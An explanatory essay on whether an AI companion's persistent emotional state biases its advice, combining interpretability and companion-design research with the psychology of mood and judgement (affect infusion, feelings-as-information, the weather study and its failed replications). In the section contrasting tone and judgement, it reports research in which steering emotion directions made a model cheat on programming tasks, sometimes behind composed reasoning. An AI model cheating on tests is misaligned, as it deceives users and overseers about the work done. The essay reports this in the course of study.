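# Does an AI companion's lasting emotional state bias its judgement and advice as mood biases people's?

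## What a companion's emotional state is, and what it would mean for it to bias judgement

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to over weeks or months for company, and often for advice. They run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes users who consult such models about health, relationships, money and identity, partly because the models are cheap, always available and seem non-judgemental. Some companions also have a carried state, a record of their own emotional condition that is stored outside the model, kept from one conversation to the next and used in generating replies. Qin, Huang and colleagues built one such companion, Auri, and ran it on an instant-messaging app (*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, 2026).

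Suppose a user asks such a companion whether to leave a salaried job to open a café, with nine months of savings to live on, and what it means that the user's sister has been silent for a week. The carried state includes a number for valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. The stored valence is −0.6 on one day and +0.6 on another. Everything else is the same on both days, including the model, the wording of the questions, what the companion has on file about the user, the café's prospects and the sister's reasons for not writing. If the companion gives the café worse odds on the −0.6 day, or takes the sister's silence for anger only on that day, then its carried state has changed its judgement about something the state has no bearing on.

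### The vocabulary of affect

Psychologists use *affect* as the general word for moods and emotions. *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (Forgas, 2014) defines a *mood* as mild, diffuse and fairly lasting, with no clear object. An *emotion*, such as anger at an insult, is stronger and shorter and has a definite cause. Forgas is a social psychologist whose affect infusion model predicts which kinds of thinking let mood influence a judgement. He concentrates on moods because they are more common, last longer and affect thought and behaviour more uniformly. A companion's stored valence of −0.6 looks more like a mood than an emotion, because it lasts from one session to the next and the number doesn't show what lowered it.

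Emotional states also vary in *arousal*, which is how activated or calm they are. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) follows the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model and rates the user's emotional state from −1 to 1 for valence and from 0 to 1 for arousal. Auri, a companion that carries its own state, applies the same two scales to itself and adds one for physical energy. It starts out neutral on valence and halfway up the other two.

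*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) gives word pairs that isolate each dimension. Pride and shame both concern the self but differ in valence, while contentment and elation are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Valence and arousal alone can't distinguish guilt from embarrassment, or anger from indignation. A valence of −0.6 could mean gloom at low arousal and dread at high arousal, so arousal also has to stay fixed in the café case.

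Whether a feeling biases judgement also depends on its cause. *Integral affect* comes from the matter being judged, like the unease someone feels when reading the café's rent figures. *Incidental affect* comes from something else, such as bad weather or an argument that morning. According to the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, as reported by Forgas, incidental affect influences judgement because people ask themselves how they feel about something and mistake a feeling they already had for a reaction to it. Incidental affect carries no information about the matter being judged, but integral affect can, so a judgement that follows integral affect isn't necessarily biased.

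Much of what moves Auri's valence is incidental. The system simulates a daily life for Auri, with concerts, study, rest and meals, and each activity updates the stored state. In one example from Qin and colleagues, a pleasant meal brings a low state back towards neutral, though the meal has no bearing on whether a café will survive.

Storing an emotional state can also turn integral affect into incidental affect. Suppose the companion's valence fell because the user spent Monday evening going through a bleak set of accounts for the café. On Tuesday the low value is still stored, but without its cause, and it is also present when the companion considers the question about the sister.

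Zare separates what a state feels like from the causal role it plays. Experimenters can test the causal role by changing the state and observing the effects. Whether or not the companion feels anything at −0.6, they can raise that value to +0.6 and see whether its estimate for the café changes.

### What a language model keeps between calls

A language model runs only while it is computing a reply to a message. Bertina and Shakeri describe each reply as a function of the model's fixed weights (the numbers set during training), the current prompt and the random sampling that picks the words. Nothing from last week's conversation affects the reply unless someone puts it into the prompt.

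OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* to send the full conversation history with every request, because the interface is stateless by default. Both companies can also store the history for developers. OpenAI offers a conversation object that an app can reopen in a later session or on another device, and Anthropic is testing threads that expire five minutes after the last request. This saves developers some work, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain of responses as new input each time.

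So the continuity has to come from outside the model. When the user opens the app on Tuesday and asks about the café, the app looks up the stored valence, converts it into a form the model can process, such as a phrase about being tired or downcast, and puts it in the prompt with the remembered facts and the new question. The model receives all of it as one stretch of text. Users may well feel they are talking to a stable partner who remembers them, but Bertina and Shakeri attribute that stability to the surrounding infrastructure and product design. Anthropic's interface also lets developers write the assistant's earlier messages themselves, so a line in which the companion recalls a miserable Monday is valid input whether the model generated it on Monday or a programmer just typed it.

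The effect of mood on judgement is easier to study in a companion than in a person, whose mood can't be set exactly and who can't repeat the same conversation afresh. A researcher can set a companion's mood to −0.6 with one database edit, then rerun the same conversation at +0.6.

### Three things a "persistent emotional state" can be

The phrase covers at least three different arrangements, and a finding about one of them may not hold for the others.

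The simplest kind of emotional state is a stored state variable, a handful of numbers that software updates by a fixed rule. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) uses three: valence, arousal and dominance, which is roughly how much in control the agent is. Subaharan states that these numbers are stored outside the model and are not part of its hidden activations. At each turn, the system writes them into the prompt as a natural-language instruction. A word-list sentiment scorer supplies the raw signal, and Subaharan does not claim that the numbers are faithful to human psychology. The −0.6 in the café case is the value of such a variable.

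A companion may also, or instead, store memories with emotional content. Auri keeps a time-indexed record of past exchanges, including their emotional context, and draws on it in later sessions. Such a memory might note that the user's last business closed after a year and that the conversation about it was sad. Unlike a bare number, the note contains evidence, so if it makes the companion more doubtful about the café, that could be good judgement. An experimenter who swaps a sad memory for a happy one therefore changes the facts along with the feeling. Qin and colleagues separated the two kinds of storage by running, for comparison, a version of the companion that remembered facts across sessions but tracked no emotional state.

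Zare doubts that either kind provides much continuity by itself. On this view, an external log is not yet autobiographical memory, and what matters is whether a retrieved record lastingly changes how the system evaluates things or merely adds text to the prompt. Added text might still be enough to bias advice, because it only has to influence the current answer.

A companion's "emotional state" can also mean lasting activity inside the model, which is closest to what people usually imagine when they hear that a companion is in a low mood. The best evidence so far is against this, at least in a simple form. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. These vectors are mostly "local",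 meaning they track whichever emotion is relevant to the words at hand. They can track a fictional character's fear during a story, then return to tracking the emotion relevant to the assistant's own part afterwards.

The researchers then searched for a lasting signal by training a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. It picked the right one of fifteen emotions between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. They think a lasting state, if one exists, may take a more complicated form or be stored in the intermediate results that the model keeps for earlier words and can use later.

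In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two meaningless locations with names like "Zone K7". They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant direction to its internal activity during the passages about one zone, which is called steering. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The visible text was identical in every condition, yet in five of seven models the choice leaned towards a zone with pleasant steering and away from one with unpleasant steering. All of this happened inside one conversation, and an app that saves only text and numbers when a conversation ends loses the internal activity that carried the effect.

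A model's activations reset when a conversation ends, so in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) saved an emotion vector from each experience and added it back into the model's activations when a similar situation came up. On their own, the saved vectors made the model's stories more threatening in places that resembled earlier danger, but they had no significant effect on its decisions. When the prompt also included a written account of the past events, the model made good choices 80 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the written account alone. The model had only one billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people talk to. Still, a stored state can apparently change how a model writes about a situation without changing what it chooses.

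It's also unclear how far any of this internal activity resembles emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the Claude findings, argues that the representations change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotion does in animals and people. If that is right, we can't assume that a model's "low mood" affects its judgement in the same way a human one does.

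### A change of tone and a change of judgement

A companion's emotional state might change its tone, its judgement or both, but only a change of judgement counts as the bias in question. Saying "I'm a bit low today, but let's look at your café" is a change of tone, as are shorter sentences, fewer exclamation marks and a slower warm-up. The designers of these companions want such changes, and a user may like them too. The companion's judgement has changed if it puts the café's chance of surviving two years at 35 per cent instead of 50 (both figures are invented), or reads the sister's silence as a grudge when it would otherwise have guessed at a busy week. One way to tell the two apart is to delete every remark about the companion's own state, make the style neutral and check whether the claims about the café and the sister still differ from those it would otherwise have made.

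Some cases are harder to classify. A gloomy companion might give no number but list five ways cafés fail and one way they succeed. This counts as judgement, because much of advice is choosing which considerations to mention.

Most of the work on carried states has measured tone, or how users respond to it. Subaharan gave a model one fixed prompt under several emotional settings, which is close to the café experiment, but he reports differences in tone, assertiveness and conciliatory language. Qin and colleagues studied 96 people over 21 days and asked about the companion's coherence, the appropriateness of its responses and the users' own feelings. In one group of fifteen, Auri ran for a week without its emotional component and then for a week with it. The share who rated its help in the top half of the scale rose from 20 to 67 per cent. It also rose, from 50 to 67 per cent, among people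 who had the full system throughout, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. Users can also find a reply appropriate without any way of knowing that the companion would have advised the opposite the day before.

An even tone also doesn't show that the judgement is unaffected. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research on Claude, describes programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. When researchers strengthened the direction for desperation in the model's activity, it cheated more often, in some cases with reasoning that read as composed and methodical. When they weakened the direction for calm, it also cheated more, but with outbursts in capital letters. Cheating on a programming test is very different from advising on a café, and the researchers changed the model's activity directly instead of writing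 a mood into its prompt. The composed cases are still the worrying ones for advice, because the user gets no warning such as "I'm a bit low today" that would give them a reason to discount it.

The direct way to look for the bias is a state-swap test: put the same question to the same companion with only its carried state changed, and compare the judgements. If J(s) is the companion's average estimate of the café's chances when its stored valence is s, the quantity of interest is

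J(+0.6) − J(−0.6).

With the invented figures above, the difference is 15 percentage points. A positive difference would be mood congruence, the tendency of memory and judgement to lean toward the current mood. Nobody needs to know the café's true chances to run the test. It shows that an irrelevant input changes the answer, but not which of the two answers is nearer the truth.

The comparison has to use averages because a model can answer the same problem differently from one run to the next, even when the input is identical. Lee and Park (2026) found this in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, which gave Korean-language decision problems to 26 models. One gloomy reply and one cheerful reply therefore can't show that the emotional state made the difference. The tester has to repeat the question many times in each state and check whether the difference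 between states is larger than the variation within each state. Lee and Park also found that models can reverse a decision when their previous answer is included in the context, so each repetition needs a fresh copy of the conversation in which the companion hasn't yet said anything about the café.

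## How mood enters human judgement

A state-swap test can show that a companion's stored mood changes its answer, but not how. Psychologists have two main explanations of how mood affects people's judgement. Either mood changes which memories and interpretations come to mind, or people treat the mood itself as evidence about whatever they are judging. Forgas's affect infusion model combines the two and predicts when each applies. Whether a language model has anything comparable is a separate matter. Suppose the user takes both questions, about the café and the sister's silence, to a human friend who slept badly and found a parking fine on the windscreen that morning.

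### Mood and memory

In 1981 the psychologist Gordon Bower proposed that memory is a network in which each emotion has its own node, linked to the ideas and experiences that go with it. When someone becomes sad, the sadness node becomes active and "spreads activation throughout the memory structures to which it is connected", in Bower's words (quoted in Forgas, 1991, *Affective influences on interpersonal perceptions*). Psychologists call this priming, and it makes the connected material easier to retrieve, even though the person hasn't tried to retrieve it.

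If Bower is right, a sad person should notice sad things more, learn them more readily and read ambiguous events in a sad way. The network also implies mood-state dependent memory, which is easy to confuse with mood congruence. A person who learned a list of emotionally neutral words while sad should recall it better when sad again.

The friend's bad morning makes it easier to remember two acquaintances whose restaurants closed than the one whose bakery is doing well. It also brings back the sister's quarrel with the user last Christmas. Each memory may be accurate, and the friend has no sense of being unfair, but together they are a lopsided sample of what the friend knows.

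*Affect and Thought*, a textbook chapter by Forgas, reviews the evidence on mood and recall. Bower found that happy and sad people remembered more details from childhood and more events from recent weeks when these matched their current mood. In other experiments, people completed fragments such as "can-" with the first word they thought of. Happy people produced more pleasant words, like "candy", and sad people more unpleasant ones, like "cancer".

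In 1984, Forgas, Bower and Krantz tested whether mood affects how people interpret behaviour. They filmed pairs of students in four conversations that varied in formality and intimacy. A day later they used hypnosis to make the students happy or sad, showed them the film and asked them to identify skilled and unskilled behaviour in themselves and their partners. Happy students saw more skilled and less unskilled behaviour than sad students in all four conversations. Forgas suggests in *The role of affect in social thinking and interpersonal behaviour* that a smile that looks friendly in a good mood may look awkward in a bad one. If mood can change what people see on film, it can have an even greater effect on how they interpret not hearing from a sister.

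Reading times give more specific support to the network. In 1987 Forgas and Bower had people read good and bad details about strangers on a computer that timed them. People spent longer on details that matched their mood, but were quicker to make judgements that matched it. Forgas suggests that people read matching details more slowly because these details connect with many active associations, and forming those connections takes time and makes learning more thorough. Once the connections are in place, a matching judgement comes more easily. This pattern would be hard to explain if mood simply moved the final rating up or down.

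Bower and Forgas assumed about six emotions, so each emotion's node must connect to an enormous number of memories. Critics have objected that activation spread over so many memories might be too thin to prime any. In *Mood and Memory*, a thesis that reviews the model and its critics, Nutt (2008) reports Forgas's answer that mood adds activation to ideas something else has already primed, rather than priming everything of the same valence. On this version, the question about the café activates the friend's memories of restaurants, and the low mood from the parking fine favours memories of the failed ones. Nutt points out that the original network theory doesn't explicitly include this assumption.

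### Mood as evidence

Schwarz and his colleague Gerald Clore developed the feelings-as-information account, in which people mistake an existing mood for a reaction to what they are judging. This doesn't depend on biased recall. The friend hears the café plan, notices a sinking feeling and concludes that the plan is poor, perhaps without recalling any failed restaurants.

This account predicts that a feeling will influence a judgement only if the person hasn't traced it to another cause. If someone mentions the parking fine, the friend should attribute the sinking feeling to that and stop counting it against the café. Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey on sunny and rainy days is the best-known test of this prediction. Bower's network gives no obvious reason to expect this effect, because memories of closed restaurants don't become less active when the friend realises why they came to mind.

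Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as information*, argued that the research on evaluative judgements was hard to reconcile with the selective-recall explanation. Schwarz and Clore (2007) later applied the feelings-as-information principle to experiences other than mood, including surprise, boredom and how easily thoughts come to mind.

The two explanations also differ on how mood effects should vary in size. According to Forgas, the effect is all-or-nothing under the feelings-as-information account, since a person either bases the judgement on the feeling or doesn't. Under the priming account, the size of the effect depends on how much primed material goes into the judgement.

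One set of results was hard to explain with the feelings-as-information account. When Forgas, Bower and Moylan asked students to explain their own and others' exam results, sad students blamed their own failures on lasting faults in themselves and put their successes down to luck or circumstances. Yet they still gave other students credit for success and didn't blame them for failure. If people treated sadness as evidence about whatever they were judging, the sad students should have judged others more harshly too. Schwarz and Herbert Bless replied that people use a feeling to judge whatever they attribute it to, and that these students attributed their sadness to themselves.

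Forgas prefers to explain such differences by selective recall, and adds that social norms discourage people from criticising others. The finding suggests that a low mood might damage the friend's opinion of the user less than the friend's opinion of themselves.

The feelings-as-information account best fits quick answers on matters of little personal importance. Forgas and Moylan asked almost a thousand people leaving cinemas about their own lives, politicians and the future. Those who had seen a happy film gave more positive answers than those who had seen a sad or aggressive one. People answering a stranger's questions on their way out have little reason to search their memories, so their mood is a convenient substitute. Forgas considers the account incomplete for more elaborate judgements, because it explains how people judge without examining the facts but not how mood and facts combine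 when people do examine them.

### Four ways of reaching a judgement

Forgas set out the four strategies of the affect infusion model in the 1991 chapter and published the model under that name in 1995. Its central claim is that how a person works out a judgement determines how much mood influences it. The strategies differ in effort and openness. A strategy is more open the more the person searches for information and constructs a new answer, instead of retrieving an old one or working towards one they already want.

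| Strategy | Effort | Search | When people use it | Expected effect of mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Low | Closed | They already have a settled view of a familiar matter | Little or none |
| Motivated processing | High | Closed | They want to reach a particular outcome | Little or none, or a shift against the mood |
| Heuristic processing | Low | Open | They have no settled view and little time, attention or interest | Judgement leans towards the mood if they use it as a shortcut |
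| Substantive processing | High | Open | The matter is new or complex, and they have the capacity and motivation to work on it | Judgement leans towards the mood through primed memories and interpretations |

In the outline of the model that Nutt reproduces, the strategy people use depends on features of the target (the matter or person being judged), the judge and the situation. The target's features are its familiarity, typicality, complexity and difficulty. The judge's are goals, personal relevance, mental capacity and current mood. The situation's are publicity, scrutiny, social desirability and the need for accuracy. Forgas also assumes that people are "cognitive misers" who use the least effortful strategy that will do.

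The 1991 version puts many of these features into a flowchart. The first factor is probably whether the target is familiar and the person has already judged it. If so, and the matter isn't important enough to reconsider, the person retrieves that judgement. Otherwise, a strong wish for a particular outcome leads to motivated processing. Without such a wish, the choice between heuristic and substantive processing depends on mental capacity, how much the person wants to be accurate, and mood. Forgas stresses that substantive processing, which many theories of judgement treat as normal, may be only a fallback when no other strategy fits.

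The friend could answer the café question in any of the four ways. A friend who has said for years that nobody should open a restaurant will probably say so again. That view may be badly mistaken, but not because of the friend's mood this morning. A friend who works with the user and dreads losing a colleague may look for reasons for the user to stay in the job, in which case the friend's goal slants the advice, rather than mood.

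If the user catches the friend between two meetings, the friend may treat the sinking feeling as an opinion. Heuristic processing doesn't have to use mood, though. The friend could instead use another shortcut, such as the café's resemblance to one that failed, and then mood has no direct part in the answer. If the friend spends an evening on the accounts, the processing is substantive. The friend has to interpret whether nine months of savings is plenty or too little, and whether the empty shop next door would mean less competition or a street in decline. Each interpretation is another point at which the low mood can affect the answer.

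It is harder to tell which kind of processing the sister's silence would prompt. The friend may know her well, which makes direct access more likely, and if she always goes quiet when work is busy, the friend can simply say so. But a week without a message may be out of character. Forgas holds that an unusual context can prompt substantive processing even of a familiar target, because the stored judgement no longer fits. The friend then has to construct an explanation from very little information, with no figures to check it against. Of the two questions, this one seems more open to the influence of mood, at least for a friend who knows a few firm facts about cafés. If the sister were likely to hear the answer, the friend's wish not to offend her could keep mood from affecting it.

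Motivated processing can produce results that priming alone wouldn't. In experiments that Forgas describes in the 1991 chapter, happy, sad and neutral people chose a partner for a joint task, either for themselves or for someone else. In the first, they saw twelve features of each of four candidates, some social and some relevant to the task. Sad people preferred pleasant company when choosing for themselves, but competence when choosing for someone else. In a second experiment, which recorded every information card people looked at, sad people also decided relatively quickly when choosing for themselves. They seem to have been looking for someone who would cheer them up, and their mood didn't simply make every candidate look worse.

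The same wish to feel better can reverse mood congruence. Josephson, Singer and Salovey found that people without depression who first recalled sad memories in a sad mood then moved on to happy ones unprompted. So a friend who first thinks of failed restaurants may then think of successful ones.

Motivated processing is also the part of the model that critics find least clear. Nutt lists several critics, including Schwarz and the psychologist Alice Isen, who complain that Forgas doesn't specify well enough what limits or prevents mood congruence. Forgas partly accepts this. Whenever an experiment finds no mood effect, a defender can say that the participants must have been motivated or must have retrieved an old answer. The model is therefore testable only if researchers can tell which strategy people used without looking at the mood effect itself. Forgas uses processing times and memory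 to identify the strategy, but Isen and others doubt that these measures are enough to do so.

### More thought, more mood

According to the affect infusion model, careful thought can make a judgement more susceptible to mood. A friend who spends a whole evening constructing an answer draws on far more memories and interpretations than one who repeats an old opinion, and a low mood can colour any of them. Mood effects don't simply grow with time spent, however, because quick heuristic answers are also open to mood and long motivated ones mostly aren't. The model predicts that, within open, constructive thinking, judgements that need more work will be more affected by mood.

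Forgas first tested this in a 1992 experiment in which people read about characters who were either typical of their group, such as an ordinary medical student, or an odd mixture, such as a medical student who was also a hippy. Forgas reports that mood affected impressions of the odd characters significantly more. People also took longer to form those impressions, as the model requires.

Forgas (1992), in *Mood and the perception of unusual people*, found the same pattern in 66 people, who saw and heard mood-inducing material in what they took to be a separate experiment. Those in a good mood judged characters more favourably than those in a bad mood, and the difference was significantly larger for atypical characters. People in a good mood also recalled typical characters better, while those in a bad mood recalled atypical ones better.

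The experiments on couples control more closely for what people are judging. In one, participants rated the same person as half of a couple who were either well matched or badly matched in looks. Mood affected the rating more when the couple were badly matched, which the person's own qualities can't explain because the person was the same in both couples. Forgas found a similar result when participants rated Asian and white people shown in same-race or mixed-race pairs. Mood had more influence on ratings of people in mixed-race pairs, which Forgas took to be more unusual to participants.

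Forgas extended this work in *Strange couples* (1995), which reports four experiments. Atypical targets increased the effects of both good and bad moods on judgement in the first experiment and on memory in the second. The third varied the degree of atypicality, and mood effects were largest for the most mismatched couples, intermediate for partly matched ones and smallest for well-matched ones. This graded result is more convincing than a single comparison, which could reflect a peculiarity of one couple.

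In the fourth experiment, Forgas tested the proposed reason for the effect by measuring how long people took over their judgements. He used path analysis, a statistical method for estimating whether one variable affects another through a third, and consistently linked the greater mood effects for odd couples to longer judgement times. This fits the model well but doesn't prove that the extra time caused the greater mood effects. People took longer because the couples were strange, and strangeness could also make mood matter in other ways, such as by leaving more room for interpretation.

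Judgements about a partner of several years are a harder test of mood's influence, because people should already have settled opinions about someone they know so well. In 1994 Forgas ran three experiments in which a total of 306 people explained minor and serious conflicts in their own relationships. Forgas reports in *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* that people in a negative mood more often chose internal, stable and global causes, meaning that they traced a quarrel to someone's character rather than a bad day, expected the cause to last, and thought it affected the whole relationship. Mood had a greater effect on explanations of serious conflicts. In the third experiment, which repeated the work in the laboratory and recorded response times, people also spent longer on the serious conflicts.

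These experiments come closest to the question about the sister. They suggest that knowing someone well gives limited protection against mood's influence when the matter is serious and the cause unclear. A friend in a low mood might assume a late reply was due to a busy week, but spend an hour thinking about a week's silence and end up resentful.

All of these tests come from Forgas's own research, and independent results are less consistent. Itoh (2002) tried to replicate the 1992 findings in *Mood effects on the impression formation of typical and atypical targets*, but found that good mood made judgements more favourable only for typical people, the reverse of the predicted pattern.

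Kosnes, Pothos and Tapper (2010), in *Increased affective influence*, varied how long people had to think. They asked 117 students to write about a happy or sad experience and then showed them a 20-second animation of a man and a woman talking, with their faces hidden. The students had either 30 seconds or three minutes to choose descriptions of the scene, including whether the conversation was excited, heated or neutral. Of those given 30 seconds, 64 per cent chose an interpretation that matched their mood, compared with 43 per cent of those given three minutes. Giving students more categories and more statements to choose from made no significant difference.

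This appears to contradict the idea that longer thinking lets in more mood. The model can explain it, because students in a hurry may have used their mood as a shortcut. But Kosnes and colleagues had no separate evidence of which strategy anyone used, and they didn't measure whether students used the full three minutes. The longer list of descriptions also didn't make the couple any stranger. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Forgas's results with odd couples, though it shows that extra time alone doesn't necessarily increase the effect of mood. Telling the tired friend to think longer about the café could make the advice better or worse, depending on how the friend uses the time.

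One of Forgas's own experiments also found that more deliberation didn't always increase mood effects. People rated groups such as farmers, Catholics and doctors, once alone and once after a group discussion, two weeks apart. Happy people's ratings became more extreme after discussion, but sad people's didn't, and if anything their negative ratings became slightly milder. Forgas suggests that the combination of a negative mood and discussion made people more careful and reminded them of the norms against speaking badly of others.

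### Mood and the style of thinking

That explanation relies on a separate claim that mood changes how people think as well as what comes to mind. Researchers first thought that people in a good mood protect it by avoiding effort, while people in a bad mood make an effort to improve it. Bless and Klaus Fiedler later described the difference in terms of where people direct their attention. A bad mood encourages accommodation, or attending closely to new information from outside, while a good mood encourages assimilation, or fitting new information into what one already knows. Forgas describes negative mood as a mild alarm signal and positive mood as a sign that the situation is safe and familiar.

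*Mood and the impact of category membership and individuating information* examined this difference in four experiments with 419 students. The students learned which group a person belonged to and read details about that individual. Those details influenced sad students' impressions. A friend thinking this way would look at the user's accounts instead of relying on what everyone says about cafés.

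In *She just doesn't look like a philosopher*, Forgas (2011) studied the halo effect, in which an irrelevant quality of a person influences the overall impression of them. The 246 participants first recalled happy or sad events from their own lives. A good mood increased the halo effect, and a bad mood eliminated it.

A bad mood also made people less likely to overlook the circumstances behind someone's behaviour. Forgas asked people to judge the opinions of writers who had been made to argue for a particular view. Happy people tended to assume that the writers believed what they had written, while sad people took into account that the writers had been made to write it. The sad participants took longer, and Forgas used a statistical analysis to attribute the difference in judgement to a difference in how the two groups thought.

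In another study, students saw an intruder confront a lecturer, unaware that researchers had staged it. A week later, the researchers made the students happy or sad and asked them questions containing false details, such as a brown coat that the intruder never wore. In a later memory test, the false details had almost no effect on what students in the negative mood remembered.

The mood in that study came a week after the event, so it must have affected how the students handled the misleading questions, not how carefully they watched the intruder. Similarly, the friend's bad morning might help if the user's business plan contains a confident claim that the accounts don't support.

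More sceptical people aren't necessarily more accurate, however. Forgas and Rebekah East asked people to rate how genuine various facial expressions were. People in a negative mood trusted positive, neutral and negative expressions less, which shows only that they were more suspicious. A second study measured accuracy by showing participants films of people denying a theft. The researchers knew which half were lying, and the people filmed were offered free cinema tickets if they were believed. Only participants in a negative mood detected the lies better than chance.

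Koch and Forgas found a related benefit when people judged obscure claims, such as the true claim that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood instead of iron. People usually find a statement more believable when it's easy to read, and Schwarz and Clore think this sense of ease is one of the feelings people use as evidence. Koch and Forgas printed 30 statements in either high or low contrast. Happy people trusted the easily read ones more, but sad people didn't. A low mood can therefore lead people to rely less on one irrelevant feeling even while the mood itself influences their judgement.

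Thinking style also complicates the affect infusion model, because mood helps to determine how people think as well as what they conclude. A good mood favours heuristic processing, in which people may use the mood as a shortcut, while a bad mood favours substantive processing, in which the mood can prime memories and interpretations. However, Forgas has called the effect of negative mood on processing an unresolved issue. Isen disputes that happy people think carelessly, and argues that a good mood helps people solve problems and consider several factors at once.

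If both of Forgas's claims are right, the friend's bad morning makes failed restaurants easier to remember and makes the friend more likely to notice that the café's accounts leave out the cost of repairs. Both effects would lower the friend's estimate of the café's chances, but only the first would be a bias. In the theft study, the researchers could separate suspicion from accuracy because they knew who was lying. Nobody can check the friend's estimate that way until the café has been open for a while.

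## How large and how reliable mood effects are in people

Psychologists usually express the size of a mood effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By convention, an effect size (*d* or *g*) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose many friends estimated the café's chance of surviving two years, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A small effect would be a gap of 4 points between the average estimates of friends in good and bad moods, and a large effect would be a gap of 16. The 15-point gap imagined earlier for the companion would be nearly large on this scale.

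Some early experiments on mood and judgement reported even larger effects. Later studies with more people have mostly found much smaller effects, and for some judgements none.

### The weather study

Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) contains two experiments on self-reported life satisfaction. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a recent happy or sad event in detail, and then rated their lives as a whole. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that they told some students the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, and told others it had made them elated.

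Students who described a sad event rated their lives lower than those who described a happy one, but not if they could blame the room for how they felt. If they expected the room to make them elated and felt sad anyway, their sadness lowered their ratings more than usual. All the sad students had a sad event fresh in their minds, so selective recall should have lowered their ratings whatever they believed about the room.

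The second experiment used the weather instead. An interviewer pretending to call from out of town spoke by phone to 84 students at the University of Illinois. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, and the rainy days came several days into a new period of low cloud and rain. The interviewer said nothing about the weather to some people, casually asked others what it was like, and told the rest that the study was about weather and mood. This made six groups of about 14 people each.

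When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, people rated their lives 1.7 points lower on rainy days than on sunny days, on a ten-point scale. When the interviewer did mention it, ratings on rainy days rose to the level of those on sunny days.

Mentioning the weather made no difference on sunny days. Schwarz suggests that people feel less need to explain a good mood, so pointing out its cause changes little. If so, reminding a cheerful friend that their mood comes from a lucky win might not reduce their optimism.

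### What larger samples found

On the research-methods blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn points out that 1.7 points is large, at about one standard deviation and slightly more than the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who lost a husband or wife.

Feddersen and colleagues (2015) matched weather records to an Australian survey that questions the same people repeatedly, which let them compare each person's answers in different weather. Simonsohn reports that the effect was basically zero across 90,000 observations. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no effect in a sample of about a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. People in a large Chinese dataset did report higher life satisfaction on sunnier days, but only slightly, according to Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*

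The choice of days doesn't seem to explain the difference, even though the sunny days were the first of spring. Simonsohn notes that the Illinois students were especially unhappy on the rainy days, which were much like the days before them, and not especially happy on the sunny ones.

Schwarz objected in an email to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about people misattributing their mood, not about weather, and that the later surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the surveys don't refute the theory. But Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, observes that researchers have largely failed to detect any effect of weather on mood. If rain hardly lowers people's mood, it is hard to see how rain could, through mood, lower their life satisfaction by a full standard deviation. The original study had about 14 people per group, so its result was probably at least a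 large overestimate.

Experiments that change mood directly are a better test of the theory. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap and colleagues, 2017) reports nine of them, which found smaller and less consistent effects on life satisfaction than the early work suggested. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) reports changing most participants' moods, with little or no effect on how they described their work, health and personality. Answers to a few individual questions, including one about job satisfaction, seemed sensitive to mood, but the researchers warn that some of these results could be due to chance because they ran so many statistical tests.

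*Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024) shows, from repeated reports by the same people, that feelings and satisfaction move together in daily life. The feelings-as-information account predicts this, but the study is correlational, and a good day could improve both without one affecting the other.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues on his blog Replication Index that life-satisfaction ratings are too stable for mood to affect them strongly. When people complete a scale of several questions twice, a month apart, their scores correlate above 0.8. Moods change a lot in a month, so they can't account for much of the variation in scores. Schimmack is a fierce critic of Schwarz's work, but this argument rests on data from many other researchers.

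Life satisfaction may be a poor test of mood effects, though. Most people have thought about their own lives before and may recall a settled view, and the affect infusion model predicts that mood will hardly change such a view. The friend has no settled view of this café and may have none about the sister's silence.

### Mood and memory

Mood-congruent memory has more support, but the best estimates of its size are small. Everaert and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between explicit memory bias and depression*, combined 153 studies and found an average memory bias of g = 0.24 in people with depression. Depression is more severe and lasts longer than a bad mood after a parking fine, so one might expect the bad mood to have a smaller effect.

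Depression also involves more than low mood, including long-standing habits of thought. A second analysis, of 21 studies, separates low mood from these habits a little better because it covers people who had recovered from depression. Their bias was 0.13 under ordinary conditions, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 0.27 when researchers first induced a low mood or stress, although the confidence interval reached almost to zero.

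*Mood-congruent memory in healthy adults* (Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 studies, most of which found that people remember material better when it matches their mood. Of the 42 studies that checked mood only by self-report, 32 found this effect. The review counts positive results but doesn't estimate the effect's size, and it covers only published work, so it may miss unpublished studies that found no effect.

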